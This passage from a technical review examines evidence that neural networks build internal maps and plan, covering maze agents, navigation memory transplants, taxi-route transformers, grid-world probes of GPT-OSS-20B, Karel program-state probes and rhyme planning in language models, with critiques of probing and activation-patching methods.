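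About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of numbers. The researchers looked at these channels and found 11 in which high values marked the position of the cheese. They then replaced those 11 with activations from another maze and checked the agent's choice at the square where the paths to the cheese and the corner divide. The most likely action changed in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly through the position of the cheese, though they seem to carry other information as well.

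A cruder edit was enough to move the target. The researchers raised a single activation, one of 32,768, and the agent often walked to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. They measured this with the geometric mean of the probabilities of the t steps on the direct path to a square,

P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ)^(1/t)

The researchers removed the cheese from 13 × 13 mazes. P then averaged 0.647 over all possible targets when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. At 0.647 per step, an agent has only about a 1 per cent chance of walking ten steps without a mistake, although it can turn back if it strays. Placing cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network must also track the cheese in some other way. Targets far from the path to the top-right corner were harder to reach.

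In goal edits, removing is sometimes more effective than adding. The researchers calculated a "cheese vector" by subtracting the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese. Subtracting this vector often made the agent behave as if the cheese were gone, but adding it did not change how strongly the agent sought the cheese.

The edits show that the network causally uses an encoded goal, and that it can find its way to targets where cheese never appeared in training. To do this it must combine the goal with information about the walls. The edits don't show whether it compares routes, and there is a small sign that something simpler is involved. The agent was less likely to go for the cheese when it was far away in a straight line, even after Mini and colleagues controlled for the number of steps to it. If the agent worked out the route, only the number of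 steps should matter. However, removing straight-line distance from a statistical model of the agent's choices lowered the model's accuracy only from 82.4 to 81.7 per cent.

### Giving one agent another's memory

The maze agent can see the walls, but Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, trained agents that could sense only their own movement. Each agent started in an unfamiliar simulated house and had to reach a point given by its coordinates, discovering walls by bumping into them. The agents still reached the goal 95.1 per cent of the time. Their path efficiency, which compares the shortest possible path with the one taken and counts failures as zero, was 62.9 per cent. Agents without memory almost always failed, and performance improved with memory length up to about 1,000 steps.

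To find out what this memory contained, the researchers let one agent walk from start to goal, then copied its final memory into a second agent at the start. The second agent took a shorter path, with an efficiency of 85.0 per cent. It cut out detours and sometimes crossed areas the first had never visited. It did equally well going from goal to start, so the memory cannot be just a list of turns to replay.

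The rise from 62.9 to 85.0 overstates the value of the memory, because the second agent was trained separately and never attempted the episodes that the first had failed. A better comparison is with second agents that received either a blank memory or one from an untrained network led along the same path. Agents with the real memory scored 13 points higher than both, which is still a large gain for agents that cannot see.

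The transplant is a kind of activation patching between two agents, the second of which had trained with memories of this kind. It therefore shows that the memory contains spatial information an agent can learn to use, but it doesn't show that the first agent used it that way. Wijmans and colleagues also found that the memory retained little about excursions, where the agent had wandered off and come back. Some of the shortcuts may therefore come from a record of the path that omits most detours, and not from a search over a map. Routes through unvisited areas are harder to explain this way, though an agent that has trained in many houses may also make good guesses about where rooms connect.

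### When training produces a map

Agents with a depth camera performed the same task, but Wijmans and colleagues could not convincingly decode a map from their memories. They suspect that a map develops only when training offers no easier solution. Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) give this idea some support in *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*. They trained copies of GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million weights, on walks through a 4 × 4 grid. Each square's two-letter name changed from one walk to the next, so the network could not memorise the layout of names.

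One network learned to continue random walks of 120 steps. If a walk goes north from aa to bb, west to cc, south to dd and then east, the next square must be aa again, and the network can predict it only by keeping track of where the walk has been. Two other networks learned to write the shortest path between two squares. The first was given an initial walk that visited every square exactly once. The second started as a copy of the first and was trained further on random walks of 10 to 50 steps.

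To find the layer by which each network had finished building its map, the researchers set the activations on all earlier direction words to zero at one layer, leaving those on the names of the squares intact. Doing this in the early layers ruined the random-walk network's performance on loops of four or more steps, but from layer 8 onwards it made no difference. By then the activations on the names must have contained the positions, and a linear probe could read the coordinates from them. In the shortest-path networks, accuracy recovered only gradually as the ablation moved to later layers, and it never became independent of the direction words.

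The random-walk network also did better on new grids, predicting a correct next step 98.3 per cent of the time on 5 × 5 grids. The first shortest-path network was perfect on the task it had trained for, but it found only 3.6 per cent of the paths from one edge of a 5 × 5 grid to the other, which require four steps in the same direction. After the extra training on random walks, it found 78 per cent of them, although it still relied on the direction words throughout.

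Baumgartner and colleagues conclude that exploration encourages a map and goal-directed training encourages shortcuts. However, their networks differ in more than the data. The random-walk network has to name the next square rather than find a path, and the last network started with what it had learned in earlier training. A network trained from scratch to find shortest paths after random walks would separate the two influences. Ivanitskiy and colleagues' result also conflicts with the conclusion, since their network formed a map when it had to solve mazes but not when it only followed corridors. Both results may depend on whether a shortcut is available. Following a corridor requires only looking up the next connection, while a random walk that returns to an old square is hard to continue without knowing its position.

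The comparison makes it hard to infer planning from a map. The network with the clearest map had no goal or reason to plan, and the networks that had to find routes lacked a map that was independent of the path taken to build it.

### Taxis and detours

None of these experiments shows how well a network performs after it is forced off its chosen path. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, without looking inside the networks. They trained transformers on taxi routes through a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Given the start, the destination and the turns so far, the network predicts the next turn. They trained some networks on shortest paths and others on random walks. Nearly every turn the networks predicted was legal, and those trained on shortest paths usually found the shortest route.

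Making legal moves can be a poor test of whether a network has an accurate map. Vafa and colleagues give the example of Connect Four played on a board with seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until the board is full. A program that chose columns at random would make legal moves in more than 99 per cent of positions without storing anything about the board. They therefore compared longer continuations. Two partial routes that have reached the same intersection and have the same destination should allow the same continuations, while routes that have reached different intersections should not. The networks did much worse on these tests. When they reconstructed the street map that best fitted a network's routes, it contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist.

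They then forced the taxis to make detours. For the network trained on shortest paths, the share of valid rides fell from 99 to 69 per cent with a 1 per cent chance of a detour at each turn, and to 8 per cent with a 10 per cent chance. If a ride takes about 32 turns, a 1 per cent chance per turn means that about 28 per cent of rides would include at least one detour, so a single detour must usually have been enough to make a ride invalid. The network trained on random walks still completed 74 per cent of rides even when detours replaced three quarters of its moves.

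Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, re-examined the random-walk network and found a much better map than one would infer from its routes. They identified a direction in the activations for each intersection. To test whether the network used these directions, they shifted its encoded position to an intersection next to the goal and checked whether its next move would reach the goal from there. This worked for 99.3 per cent of the intersections they could test, by the lenient standard of at least one success per intersection.

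To test whether the network had learned the streets, the researchers inserted the direction for one intersection, gave the network a legal move and recorded which intersection's direction grew most. The correct neighbour's direction grew most for 76.6 per cent of streets and was among the top five for 93.3 per cent. Because there were more than 4,500 possible intersections, this is good evidence that the network has learned where moves lead, which is part of a transition model. As in Othello, though, the move was already in the input.

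The failures arose because the network stopped representing its position reliably. The directions in its activations that represent different intersections overlap, and the signal for the true position weakens late in a ride if the taxi is still far from its goal. The signal for another intersection can then dominate, so that the network treats an illegal turn as legal. This situation is rare in training but common after detours that send the taxi away from its goal. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct signal or removed the interference, the probability of illegal turns fell substantially.

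The continuation tests had a similar problem. In all 146 pairs of routes that Beckmann and colleagues examined, including the 94 that failed the test, the network encoded the correct shared intersection at the end of both routes. The pairs failed because the continuations led the network into situations it handled poorly. This problem may also affect other work that relies on these measures, such as *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026), which uses them to judge the maps of transformers trained on shortest paths. The result does not show that the shortest-path network, which failed after a few detours, had an accurate map, since the edits were made to the network trained on random walks.

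Detours and edits therefore test different things. A detour tests map, position and route-finding together in a situation imposed on the network, which is why researchers have long used detours with animals. It can expose a weakness that nobody thought to look for, but it cannot locate the cause. Vafa and colleagues blamed the map, but in the random-walk network at least, the fault was in how the network found its current position on the map. An edit can isolate the cause, but its success is only weak evidence that the network works reliably. The taxi network passed the position and street tests, yet made an illegal turn in 25.6 per cent of rides when Beckmann and colleagues repeatedly forced it to take its least likely legal move.

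Neither test shows that the taxi network plans. Beckmann and colleagues found that it chooses among legal turns using an internal compass that encodes the goal's direction from the current intersection. When they fixed the compass to point north or south, the taxi went that way. When they removed it, the taxi still made legal turns but rarely reached distant goals. A legal turn in roughly the right direction is usually a good choice in Manhattan, where few streets are dead ends. In the eight-square maze above, the same rule would send the traveller into the dead end at C1.

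## Grid worlds: maps that can be read but are hard to edit

Nearly all the networks described so far learned little besides one game or one kind of route-finding. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for a map inside GPT-OSS-20B, a general-purpose language model whose weights OpenAI has published. An agent with a wrong map can seem to have no goal, so they wanted to judge the model's moves against its own map as well as the real one.

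The model receives a square grid written in symbols that show walls, open floor, its own position and a goal. The grids measure 7 to 15 squares a side and range from open floor to mazes without loops. The researchers generated 300 grids and ran the model ten times on each. At every step, the model reads the grid, reasons in writing and names one move. The next prompt shows the updated grid but none of the earlier reasoning. On the smallest grids, 97.3 per cent of the model's moves lay on a shortest route, compared with 78.7 per cent on the largest.

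### A blurred map

Arghal and colleagues recorded the model's activations at the three markers that end the prompt, before the model starts to reason. Their probe takes these activations and the coordinates of one square, and predicts what is on that square. Repeating this for every square produces a map. On 11 × 11 grids, a probe with a hidden layer got 75.7 per cent of squares right, while a linear probe got 39.1 per cent. The researchers infer that the model encodes the map non-linearly.

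That doesn't follow, because a linear probe of this kind could not have drawn the map anyway. It gives each possible label, such as "wall", a score

s(x, y) = w · h + ax + by + c

where w, a, b and c differ from label to label. On any one grid, w · h is the same for every square, so each score rises or falls at a constant rate along a row. If "wall" has the highest score at both ends of a row, it also has the highest score everywhere in between. The probe therefore cannot draw even a room with a wall on each side, however the network encodes it. The Othello probes had separate weights for each square, which avoids this problem.

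Depending on the size of the grid, the better probe correctly labelled the agent's square 72 to 100 per cent of the time and the goal's square 83 to 99 per cent of the time, but it also gave these labels to nearby squares. When Arghal and colleagues kept only the most likely square for each, the average error was less than two steps, even on the largest grids. The probe was less reliable at finding walls. The researchers do not report how well it does on an untrained network, so part of its accuracy may come from the probe's own training rather than from what the network has learned.

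### Do the moves fit the map?

At each step, the researchers compared the model's move with the best moves on the decoded map. Averaged over grid sizes, 82.5 per cent of its moves were optimal on that map. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9 per cent were optimal on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that a substantial share of the failures may come from an imprecise map rather than the lack of a goal. The table gives these percentages by wall density.

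| Wall density | Optimal on the real grid | Optimal on the decoded map | Mistakes the decoded map would justify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 100.0 | 94.6 | – |
| 0.2 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 88.4 |
| 0.4 | 88.9 | 90.0 | 82.4 |
| 0.6 | 87.3 | 80.3 | 49.6 |
| 0.8 | 84.4 | 75.4 | 47.8 |
| 1.0 | 66.6 | 65.8 | 37.4 |

The paper gives no chance level for these figures. The estimate that follows is a rough one and not a result of the study.

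The 82.5 per cent is weak evidence that the model uses the decoded map. A model that ignored this blurred map and worked from the real grid would also agree with it most of the time. For example, if the goal is six squares to the right and five up across open floor, "right" and "up" are still the best moves when the goal is two squares off on the map. The real grid accounts for more of the model's moves than the decoded map does, at 86.9 per cent on the same average.

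The model's mistakes should be more revealing, because those moves are wrong on the real grid. Suppose again that the goal is up and to the right, so the wrong moves are "down" and "left". A blurred map that puts the goal slightly below the agent would justify "down" but not "left", and one that preserves the goal's general direction would justify neither. On open floor, a blurred map would therefore usually justify fewer than half of any random mistakes, well below the 88.4 per cent in the table.

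But the model's mistakes are probably not random. If the goal is to the right, behind a pocket of walls, and the way round starts upwards, a model that tends to head straight for the goal would move right, into the pocket. The probe often misses walls, so the decoded map may show open floor there, which would make the move look correct. This tendency alone could produce a very high figure, even if the model never used the blurred map.

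In the mazes, a third of the moves are mistakes, and only 37.4 per cent of those mistakes would be correct moves if the decoded map were accurate. About a quarter of random mistakes would be correct in an unrelated maze, because only one move is right on each square. A little under half would be correct on an unrelated open grid, because two of the four directions usually lead towards the goal. The 37.4 per cent is therefore within the range that an unrelated map could produce.

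A proper baseline would blur the real grid at random by the same amount and count how many mistakes would be acceptable moves on the blurred grid. The researchers instead allowed for uncertainty by considering up to ten likely positions each for the agent and the goal. Agreement then exceeded agreement with the real grid, but adding positions also makes more moves acceptable by chance.

### Reading ten moves at once

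Arghal and colleagues also trained small transformers to predict the model's next ten moves from its activations. These decoders had to predict all ten at once, so they could not use one predicted move to work out the next. The best decoder got the first move right in 66.5 per cent of cases using activations from the end of the model's reasoning, and in 41.5 per cent using activations from before it. The earlier activations worked better for predicting five moves in a row, but the decoder got all five right only 7.3 per cent of the time.

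Random guessing would succeed 25 per cent of the time for one move and 0.25⁵, or about 0.1 per cent, for five. A decoder can easily beat the five-move figure because routes often run straight. Suppose, for illustration, that each move repeats the one before it 65 per cent of the time. A decoder that found the first move in 41.5 per cent of cases and repeated it four times would get all five right in 0.415 × 0.65⁴ = 7.4 per cent. The activations might then contain little more than the next move.

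The researchers argue that the decoder is not solving the grid itself, because a larger decoder should then do better, and a four-layer decoder did not consistently beat a two-layer one. With only 3,000 training routes, though, the larger decoder may have overfitted. The target moves also come from separate runs, each with its own reasoning. A decoder could predict them well by using the goal's position, even if the activations contained no sequence of moves.

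### Edits that change nothing

Arghal and colleagues used activation patching to test whether the model uses this information. They paired 7 × 7 grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal, so that no move was optimal on both, and kept the pairs where the model moved correctly on both grids. They then replaced activations from one run with those from the other in four places: the whole text of the grid, the changed squares alone, the end of the prompt, and the end of the reasoning. They had already probed the last two.

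Replacing activations in one layer at a time never changed the move in 456 attempts, but replacing them in all layers at once did. According to the paper's main text, this worked only when the replaced activations were those for the text of the grid or the token just before the answer. According to the appendix, it always worked. The move stayed the same in all 144 control runs where it should have.

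The successful edits are weak evidence that the model uses a map. Replacing the activations for the whole grid in every layer is much like showing the model the other grid, and replacing those just before the answer may only transfer a decision that has already been made.

The failed edits are more informative. Each one replaced all the activations at its chosen position and layer, so the failures cannot be due to a probe that picked out the wrong part of the activations. If the main text is right that even all-layer edits fail at the end of the prompt, the model probably does not depend on the map encoded there. It doesn't need to, because it can still attend to the grid earlier in the prompt.

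A model can also keep a decision in its written reasoning. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), a team that includes several of the same researchers, tested this in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, using the same model on a 9 × 9 grid with a key and a locked door. They gave the model one prompt followed by part of the reasoning it had written for a different prompt, then made it choose a move immediately. On average, it gave a 60 to 67 per cent probability to the move that the inserted reasoning had originally led to, and at most 17 per cent to the move it had originally made from the first prompt.

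Their edits to activations had much less effect. Adding a vector associated with a particular move to the last 12 tokens of reasoning produced that move in 3.6 per cent of cases, the same rate as adding a random vector. Replacing all the activations on those tokens with those from another run produced that run's move in 20.8 per cent of cases.

Two things could explain this failure. The researchers chose where to edit based on where a probe could read how decided the model was, which is different from which move it preferred. The edit also came late. The model's preference had typically settled about halfway through its reasoning, so the earlier text could restore the original choice. Okcu and colleagues caution that their failed edits do not show that the information is unused.

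### Removing what a probe finds

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model solves puzzles without writing out any reasoning. It is a small network, with 27 million weights, that refines a low-level and a high-level set of activations over as many as 16 steps. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, trained linear probes on both sets. Probes on the high-level activations were about 88 per cent accurate at detecting whether a Sudoku digit clashed with another in its row, column or box, and 95.7 per cent accurate at detecting whether the network's path through a maze was valid. But about 92 per cent of the paths were valid, so always guessing "valid" would have been almost as accurate.

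The researchers then removed the directions the probes had found. This had little effect on puzzle performance, about the same as removing random directions. But the activations as a whole clearly matter. Setting the high-level activations to zero at every step lowered the share of valid maze paths by 32.5 percentage points. Replacing the low-level activations with those from another maze at any single step from step 4 onwards lowered it by 43 to 56 points.

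The network may also encode the same facts along other directions, and the maze results give some sign of this. Rodrigues and Kang trained their probes for dead ends five times on the high-level activations. The probes were 83.5 per cent accurate, but their directions were no more alike than random ones. A stricter test would repeat the removal, training a new probe each time, as in amnesic probing. The network might then lose an ability that survives the removal of any one direction.

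Removal sometimes works. *H-Probes*, a 2026 study of hierarchical structure in language models, removed the directions that encoded distances within a problem's structure, and a reasoning model's accuracy on school mathematics fell by 5.49 points. Removing the same number of random directions lowered it by 2.75 points, so only about half of the loss is evidence that the model uses what the probe found.

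### Editing a family tree

The most precise edits to a language model's map come from *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (Qin, Cohen and Reddy, 2026), which used no grids. It tested 11 models on short descriptions of relationships, including family trees and comparisons of age. A model might read "Alice has daughter Beth. Beth has daughter Carol", then answer a question about Alice's granddaughter.

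The researchers had each model read a second text of the same form about Daisy, Eve and Fiona. In every layer, they replaced the activations on the first "Beth" in the original text with those on "Eve". Models that could do the original task then answered as if Eve were Alice's daughter and Carol's mother.

The models seem to encode a person's place in the family separately from the name, so the edit gave Beth's place to Eve. Two simpler explanations don't fit the result. If the activations on "Eve" had carried the fact that her mother was Daisy, the model should have named Daisy. If the edit had only changed the first "Beth" to "Eve" in the text, nothing would have linked Eve to Carol, because the second sentence still named Beth as Carol's mother.

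In a further test, Qin and colleagues subtracted a name's activations in one family position from its activations in another. They added the resulting vector to one person's activations and subtracted it from another's. In most settings, the model then answered as if the two people had swapped places. The researchers also edited a small set of the stored values that the model retrieves when it answers. After this edit, the model still named Beth as Alice's daughter, but named Daisy as Beth's mother. These contradictory answers suggest that the model looks up the relationship separately in each direction.

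These edits also covered many layers, but they are more informative than the all-layer edits to the grids, because replacing an entire grid should produce the other grid's move whether or not the model has a map. Putting Eve in Beth's place combined parts of two texts and produced answers that neither text supported. The evidence is limited to three people and two stated relationships, and no model had to choose an action. For longer relationships, such as grandmother, the models mostly stored the two stated links and combined them only when asked. A language model might likewise encode a grid's layout without storing a route. If so, probing for a plan before the model reasons would find little.

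### Why an edit might fail

An edit can fail because the network does not use the encoded fact, because it has other copies of that fact, or because the edit changed the wrong thing. The last possibility is easy to overlook when a probe is accurate. Suppose a network has two activations, F + N and N, where F is 1 if a door is open and 0 if it is shut, and N is an unrelated quantity. Subtracting the second activation from the first gives F, so a perfect probe has weights (1, −1). To open a shut door, the edit should add 1 to the first activation and leave the second alone. Adding half the probe's weights to the activations also makes the probe read "open", but it lowers N by a half. If the network uses N for something else, the edit may disrupt its behavior instead of producing the intended change.

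Beckmann and colleagues could read the taxi's position from the taxi network with 98.1 per cent accuracy using a linear probe, but edits along the probe's directions moved the taxi to a new position in at most 59 per cent of tests. They then replaced the probe's direction for each intersection with the average activations there minus the overall average. Edits along these new directions worked in 93 per cent of tests, compared with 8 per cent for the directions of random intersections. In the example above, a difference of averages would also give the correct edit, (1, 0), as long as N does not vary with F.

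How well an edit works also depends on the layer. In the taxi network, position was easiest to read at layer 18, but edits worked best at layer 11. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) reports a similar pattern in language models that follow spatial instructions. Patching in layers 14 to 18 shifted the answers most, while patching in the final layers had little effect. Information may remain readable in later layers after the network has finished using it.

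Researchers could distinguish the three explanations by making progressively larger edits. They would first edit only along the probe's direction, then replace all the activations at the probe's location with those from another run, and finally do the same at every location where new probes can still read the fact. The table shows whether the output should change.

| Explanation | Probe's direction only | All activations at one place | All activations at every such place |
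|---|---|---|---|
| The fact is unused | no | no | no |
| The network has other copies | no | no | yes |
| The edit used the wrong direction | no | yes | yes |

By this test, editing along the wrong direction cannot explain the grid results, because replacing all the activations in one layer also failed. It could still explain the results for the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, where larger replacements had strong effects. In the maze transformers, edits along probe directions failed but edits to sparse features succeeded, which also suggests a problem with direction.

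The larger replacements risk transferring the other run's decision along with its map. For the grids, choosing the two runs carefully could show whether an edit transferred only the decision. Suppose the goal is on the right in the run to be edited, and the model moves right. In the other run the goal is on the left, but a wall beside the agent, absent from the first grid, makes the model go up first. The researchers would leave the text of the first grid alone, replace the activations that encode the goal everywhere else, and let the model write its reasoning again. If it then moved up, the edit would have transferred only the decision. If it moved left, which it did in neither original run, it must have combined the new goal with its own walls.

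## Code and verse: program states and planned words

A computer program's state changes with each command, much as a board changes with each move. A language model that writes programs could therefore benefit from tracking that state. Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, looked for such tracking in a network with 350 million weights. They trained it on Karel, a teaching language whose programs steer a robot around an 8 × 8 grid.

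The robot obeys five commands: `move`, `turnRight`, `turnLeft`, `pickMarker` and `putMarker`. Each of the 500,000 training examples contained five pairs of grids, showing the world before and after a program ran, followed by the program. The examples left out the grids produced while the program was running. By the end of training, the network generated a program that produced all the required grids for 92.4 per cent of new examples.

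### Following the robot

Each time the network wrote a command, Jin and Rinard ran the unfinished program to find out where the robot was, which way it faced and whether an obstacle was in front of it. They trained probes to predict these three facts from the network's activations and combined the three accuracies into one score. A linear probe scored 63.2 per cent, and a probe with two hidden layers scored 82.3 per cent.

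In the second half of training, the probes' scores rose with the share of correct programs, and a straight line relating the two accounted for 82 to 90 per cent of the variation, depending on the probe. This correlation is weak evidence that the network needed the robot's state to write correct programs, because many abilities improve together during training. Scores from early in training are even less informative. At one point the network answered every request with nine `pickMarker` commands, so a probe could do well just by learning what that one program does.

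A probe with hidden layers might also work out the robot's state by running the program, if the activations held the starting grid and a list of the commands. Hewitt and Liang's random labels could not test for this, because they would destroy the program's structure along with its meaning. Jin and Rinard instead gave the commands new meanings and trained a new probe, on the same activations, to predict the robot's state under those meanings. They call this a semantic intervention, although it changes nothing inside the network.

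For example, if the robot faces north and the network writes `turnRight`, then `move`, the robot ends up one square east of its start, facing east. If the two turning commands swap meanings, the same program leaves it one square west of its start, facing west. A probe could learn either version equally well from a bare list of commands. But if the activations encode "one square east, facing east", a probe trained on the swapped meanings has to convert the real state into the imaginary one, so it should do worse. The table gives the scores in per cent.

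| Probe | Real meanings | Turns swapped | All five commands reassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| One hidden layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

The new probes did worse in every case, so the original probes cannot have been doing all the interpreting. The gap is small for swapped turns, at 1.7 points for the largest probe, but this comparison is demanding. The new path mirrors the old one unless an obstacle gets in the way, and a probe can learn to reflect it. The gaps are larger when all five commands change, because that shortcut is no longer available.

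Part of the gap may have another source. The prompt shows the grids that the program must produce, and a correct program moves the robot to the position shown there only if the commands keep their real meanings. Activations that held the commands and this final position would therefore help the original probe more than the new one, even if the network did not track the robot step by step.

Jin and Rinard also trained probes to predict the robot's state after commands that the network had not yet written. They compared the probes with a baseline that received the robot's true current state and predicted no change. One command ahead, the baseline scored 83.9 per cent and the largest probe 79.2. Two commands ahead, the largest probe scored 77.3 per cent and the baseline 75.6. The smaller probes scored below the baseline at both distances.

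The baseline has the advantage of starting with perfect knowledge of the present, while the probe works from activations. The slow decline in the probe's score, from 82.3 to 77.3, is thus better evidence that the activations carry information about the future than its narrow win over the baseline. Jin and Rinard suggest that the network encodes what it intends to write. But a probe could also predict the next few states from the goal, which is in the prompt. The same objection applies to the decoders that read ten moves at once from GPT-OSS-20B.

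None of these experiments edits the activations, so they show that the network encodes something about the robot's state but not that it uses this information to choose commands.

### Changing a variable

*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) compares activation patching to using a debugger to copy a variable's value from one paused run of a program into another. A model has no named variables to copy, so researchers have to find the directions in its activations that hold the value and replace only the part of the activations along those directions.

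*How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025) studied a network that reads short lists of assignments and gives the value of one variable. In a program that sets `a = 5`, `b = 2`, `c = a` and `d = b`, the value of `c` is 5 because `c` copies `a`. When the researchers patched in activations that carried a different starting value, the network's answer changed accordingly.

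Yet linear probes that read the activations at the end of each line recovered only 30.87 per cent of variable values and 8.90 per cent of complete program states, even at the best layer. The researchers conclude that the network passes along the values it needs and does not keep a full table of variables. The edits showed that the network uses a value, while the probes suggested that it barely represents the program's state. Probes usually have the opposite problem of finding information that the network does not use.

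The evidence from ordinary Python is much weaker. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* tested four code models on standard programming problems, using probes to read the final value of a variable. Choosing at random among the values visible in the prompt would succeed about 31 per cent of the time, and the probes scored 0.9 to 1.2 times that. A test of whether the models used the decoded value was also inconclusive. If they did, supplying a wrong value should have made their answers worse. This happened in all 18 runs on artificial data, but on real Python even wrong values improved the answers.

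Other experiments on code edit the model's judgement of whether a program is correct instead of its representation of the program's state. The debugger comparison above introduces a method for swapping this judgement. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) pushed a model's activations in directions associated with correct code while the model was writing. This fixed some errors, but constant pushing also corrupted 14.66 per cent of solutions that had been correct. A general push towards correctness does not specify that a particular variable holds 7 instead of 5, so the result is weak evidence about whether the model tracks the program's state.

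One way to avoid having to infer a program's state from activations is to train the model to write the state down. *Debugging code world models* (2026) studies models trained to write the variables' values after each line of Python. If a function sets `y` to `x + 1` and the program calls it with 3, the model should write that `x` is 3, then that `y` is 4. The state transitions are then in the model's output, where anyone can read and alter them. Most code models don't write out these steps, so researchers still have to work out what their activations contain.

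Activations can also contain information about code the model has not yet written. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports that a linear probe on activations at the end of the prompt can predict whether the model's solution will be correct, even after controlling for prompt length. The probe could be detecting how hard the problem is rather than a plan for the solution.

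### Rabbit and habit

The best-known evidence that a language model plans its output comes from verse. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic asked the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It could have written most of that line without planning the ending, and chosen a rhyme for "grab it" only when it reached the last word.

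To see whether the model planned its rhyme, the researchers broke its computation down into features, each standing for a single concept. Others had done much the same with the connections in a maze. At the line break, before the model began the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit" and changed the words leading up to it.

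The researchers then tested words that the model had not been considering. In a random sample of 25 poems, they activated a feature for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended its line with the chosen word in 70 per cent of cases. One poem about moonlight originally continued "Illuminating the peaceful night". With the "green" feature activated, the line became "Upon the meadow's verdant green". In the carrot couplet, activating "green" had an effect only at the line break, so the model seems to read the planned word from that position.

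This is good evidence that the model chose the rhyming word first and wrote the line to lead up to it, because a late change of rhyme would not have altered the whole line. The model may not always do this, since the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, though their method may have missed some.

### From accountant back to "an"

Hanna and Ameisen based the two-part test described earlier on this kind of result. They call the effect on the later word *forward planning* and the effect on the words leading up to it *backward planning*. They applied the test to five models from Alibaba's Qwen-3 family, ranging from 0.6 billion to 14 billion weights.

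Their simplest task needs a plan only one word long. A model must continue "Someone who handles financial records is". The answer is "accountant", so the next word should be "an". To choose "an" for this reason, the model must have the answer before it writes the article. The two smallest models always chose "a", which is more common in English. The models with 4 and 8 billion weights did better, and the largest produced "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that required it.

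In a related task, some of the smaller models failed to use the answer to choose the verb even when they had found it. After reading that there were five dogs and that four of them had gone away, these models correctly worked out that one remained but wrote "there are 1 dog".

Hanna and Ameisen found features for words like "accountant" and tested their effect on the choice between "a" and "an". Setting these features to zero made the models less likely to choose "an" where they had previously been right. Multiplying the features by five made the models much better at choosing "an" where they had previously been wrong, including the models with 4 and 8 billion weights. Neither edit had much effect on sentences that needed "a", perhaps because the models choose "a" by default.

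Strengthening "accountant" could also raise the probability of "an" simply because the two words have similar vectors. To rule this out, the researchers strengthened the planned word while holding all the model's other features fixed. Most of the benefit disappeared, so the planned word must act mainly through other features, such as those for choosing an article. A model might also treat "an accountant" as one long word, but that seems less plausible for "is 1 dog left".

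Couplets were much harder. The largest model found a perfect rhyme about 60 per cent of the time. The researchers weakened the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and strengthened those for another. The largest model then produced the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, which shows forward planning. To test backward planning, they took the second line that the model wrote after the edit, removed its last word and compared it with the original line. The edit had changed the line, but the new rhyme came no more easily there than at the end of the original.

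The features suggest how the models rhyme without planning. Near the end of the second line, a feature that detects the line ending became active. This made the model attend to the end of the first line, copy the rhyming sound and find a matching word. Occasionally, a feature for a specific word such as "night" became active slightly earlier, in time to produce "in the night". When Hanna and Ameisen strengthened such features in the middle of simple stories, the models sometimes built a suitable phrase around the word, and the larger models did so more often.

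### Where the rhyme is stored

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared three families of models and found that the line break in Claude's couplet is an unusual place to store a rhyme. They first trained linear probes to predict the last word of the second line. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break did clearly better than one at the first word after it. In Google's Gemma-3 family, the difference grew with model size, from 0.11 in the smallest to 0.38 in the largest. On ordinary text, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guesses based on word frequency.

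They then patched activations from one couplet into another whose first line had a different rhyme, such as "fear" into "fright". If a model uses the activations at the line break to choose its rhyme, replacing those in the "fright" run with those from the "fear" run should make the second line end in a word like "appear". The table shows how often, in per cent, the new rhyme appeared when they patched all layers.

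| Model | Patched at the rhyming word | Patched at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 14 billion weights | 63 | 7 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 76 | 1 |
| Gemma-3, 12 billion | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3, 27 billion | 85 | 67 |
| Llama-3, 8 billion | 79 | 0 |
| Llama-3, 70 billion | 75 | 2 |

Only the largest Gemma model uses the rhyme stored at the line break. In the other models, the line break may contain a copy of the rhyme, but when the copy conflicts with the original word, the output follows the original. This agrees with Hanna and Ameisen's account of the smaller Qwen models, which attend to the first line when they need a rhyme. Size alone does not explain the difference, since the Llama model with 70 billion weights is more than twice as large as the Gemma model.

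In that Gemma model, information about the rhyme moves from the rhyming word to the line break. Patching the rhyming word works well in the early layers but stops working around layer 30, where patching the line break begins to have an effect. Ma and Rui traced this transfer to five attention heads. Changing only what these heads carry from the rhyming word to the line break produced the new rhyme in 57 per cent of cases, compared with 63 per cent when they replaced all the activations at the line break in the best single layer. Changing random sets of heads had no effect.

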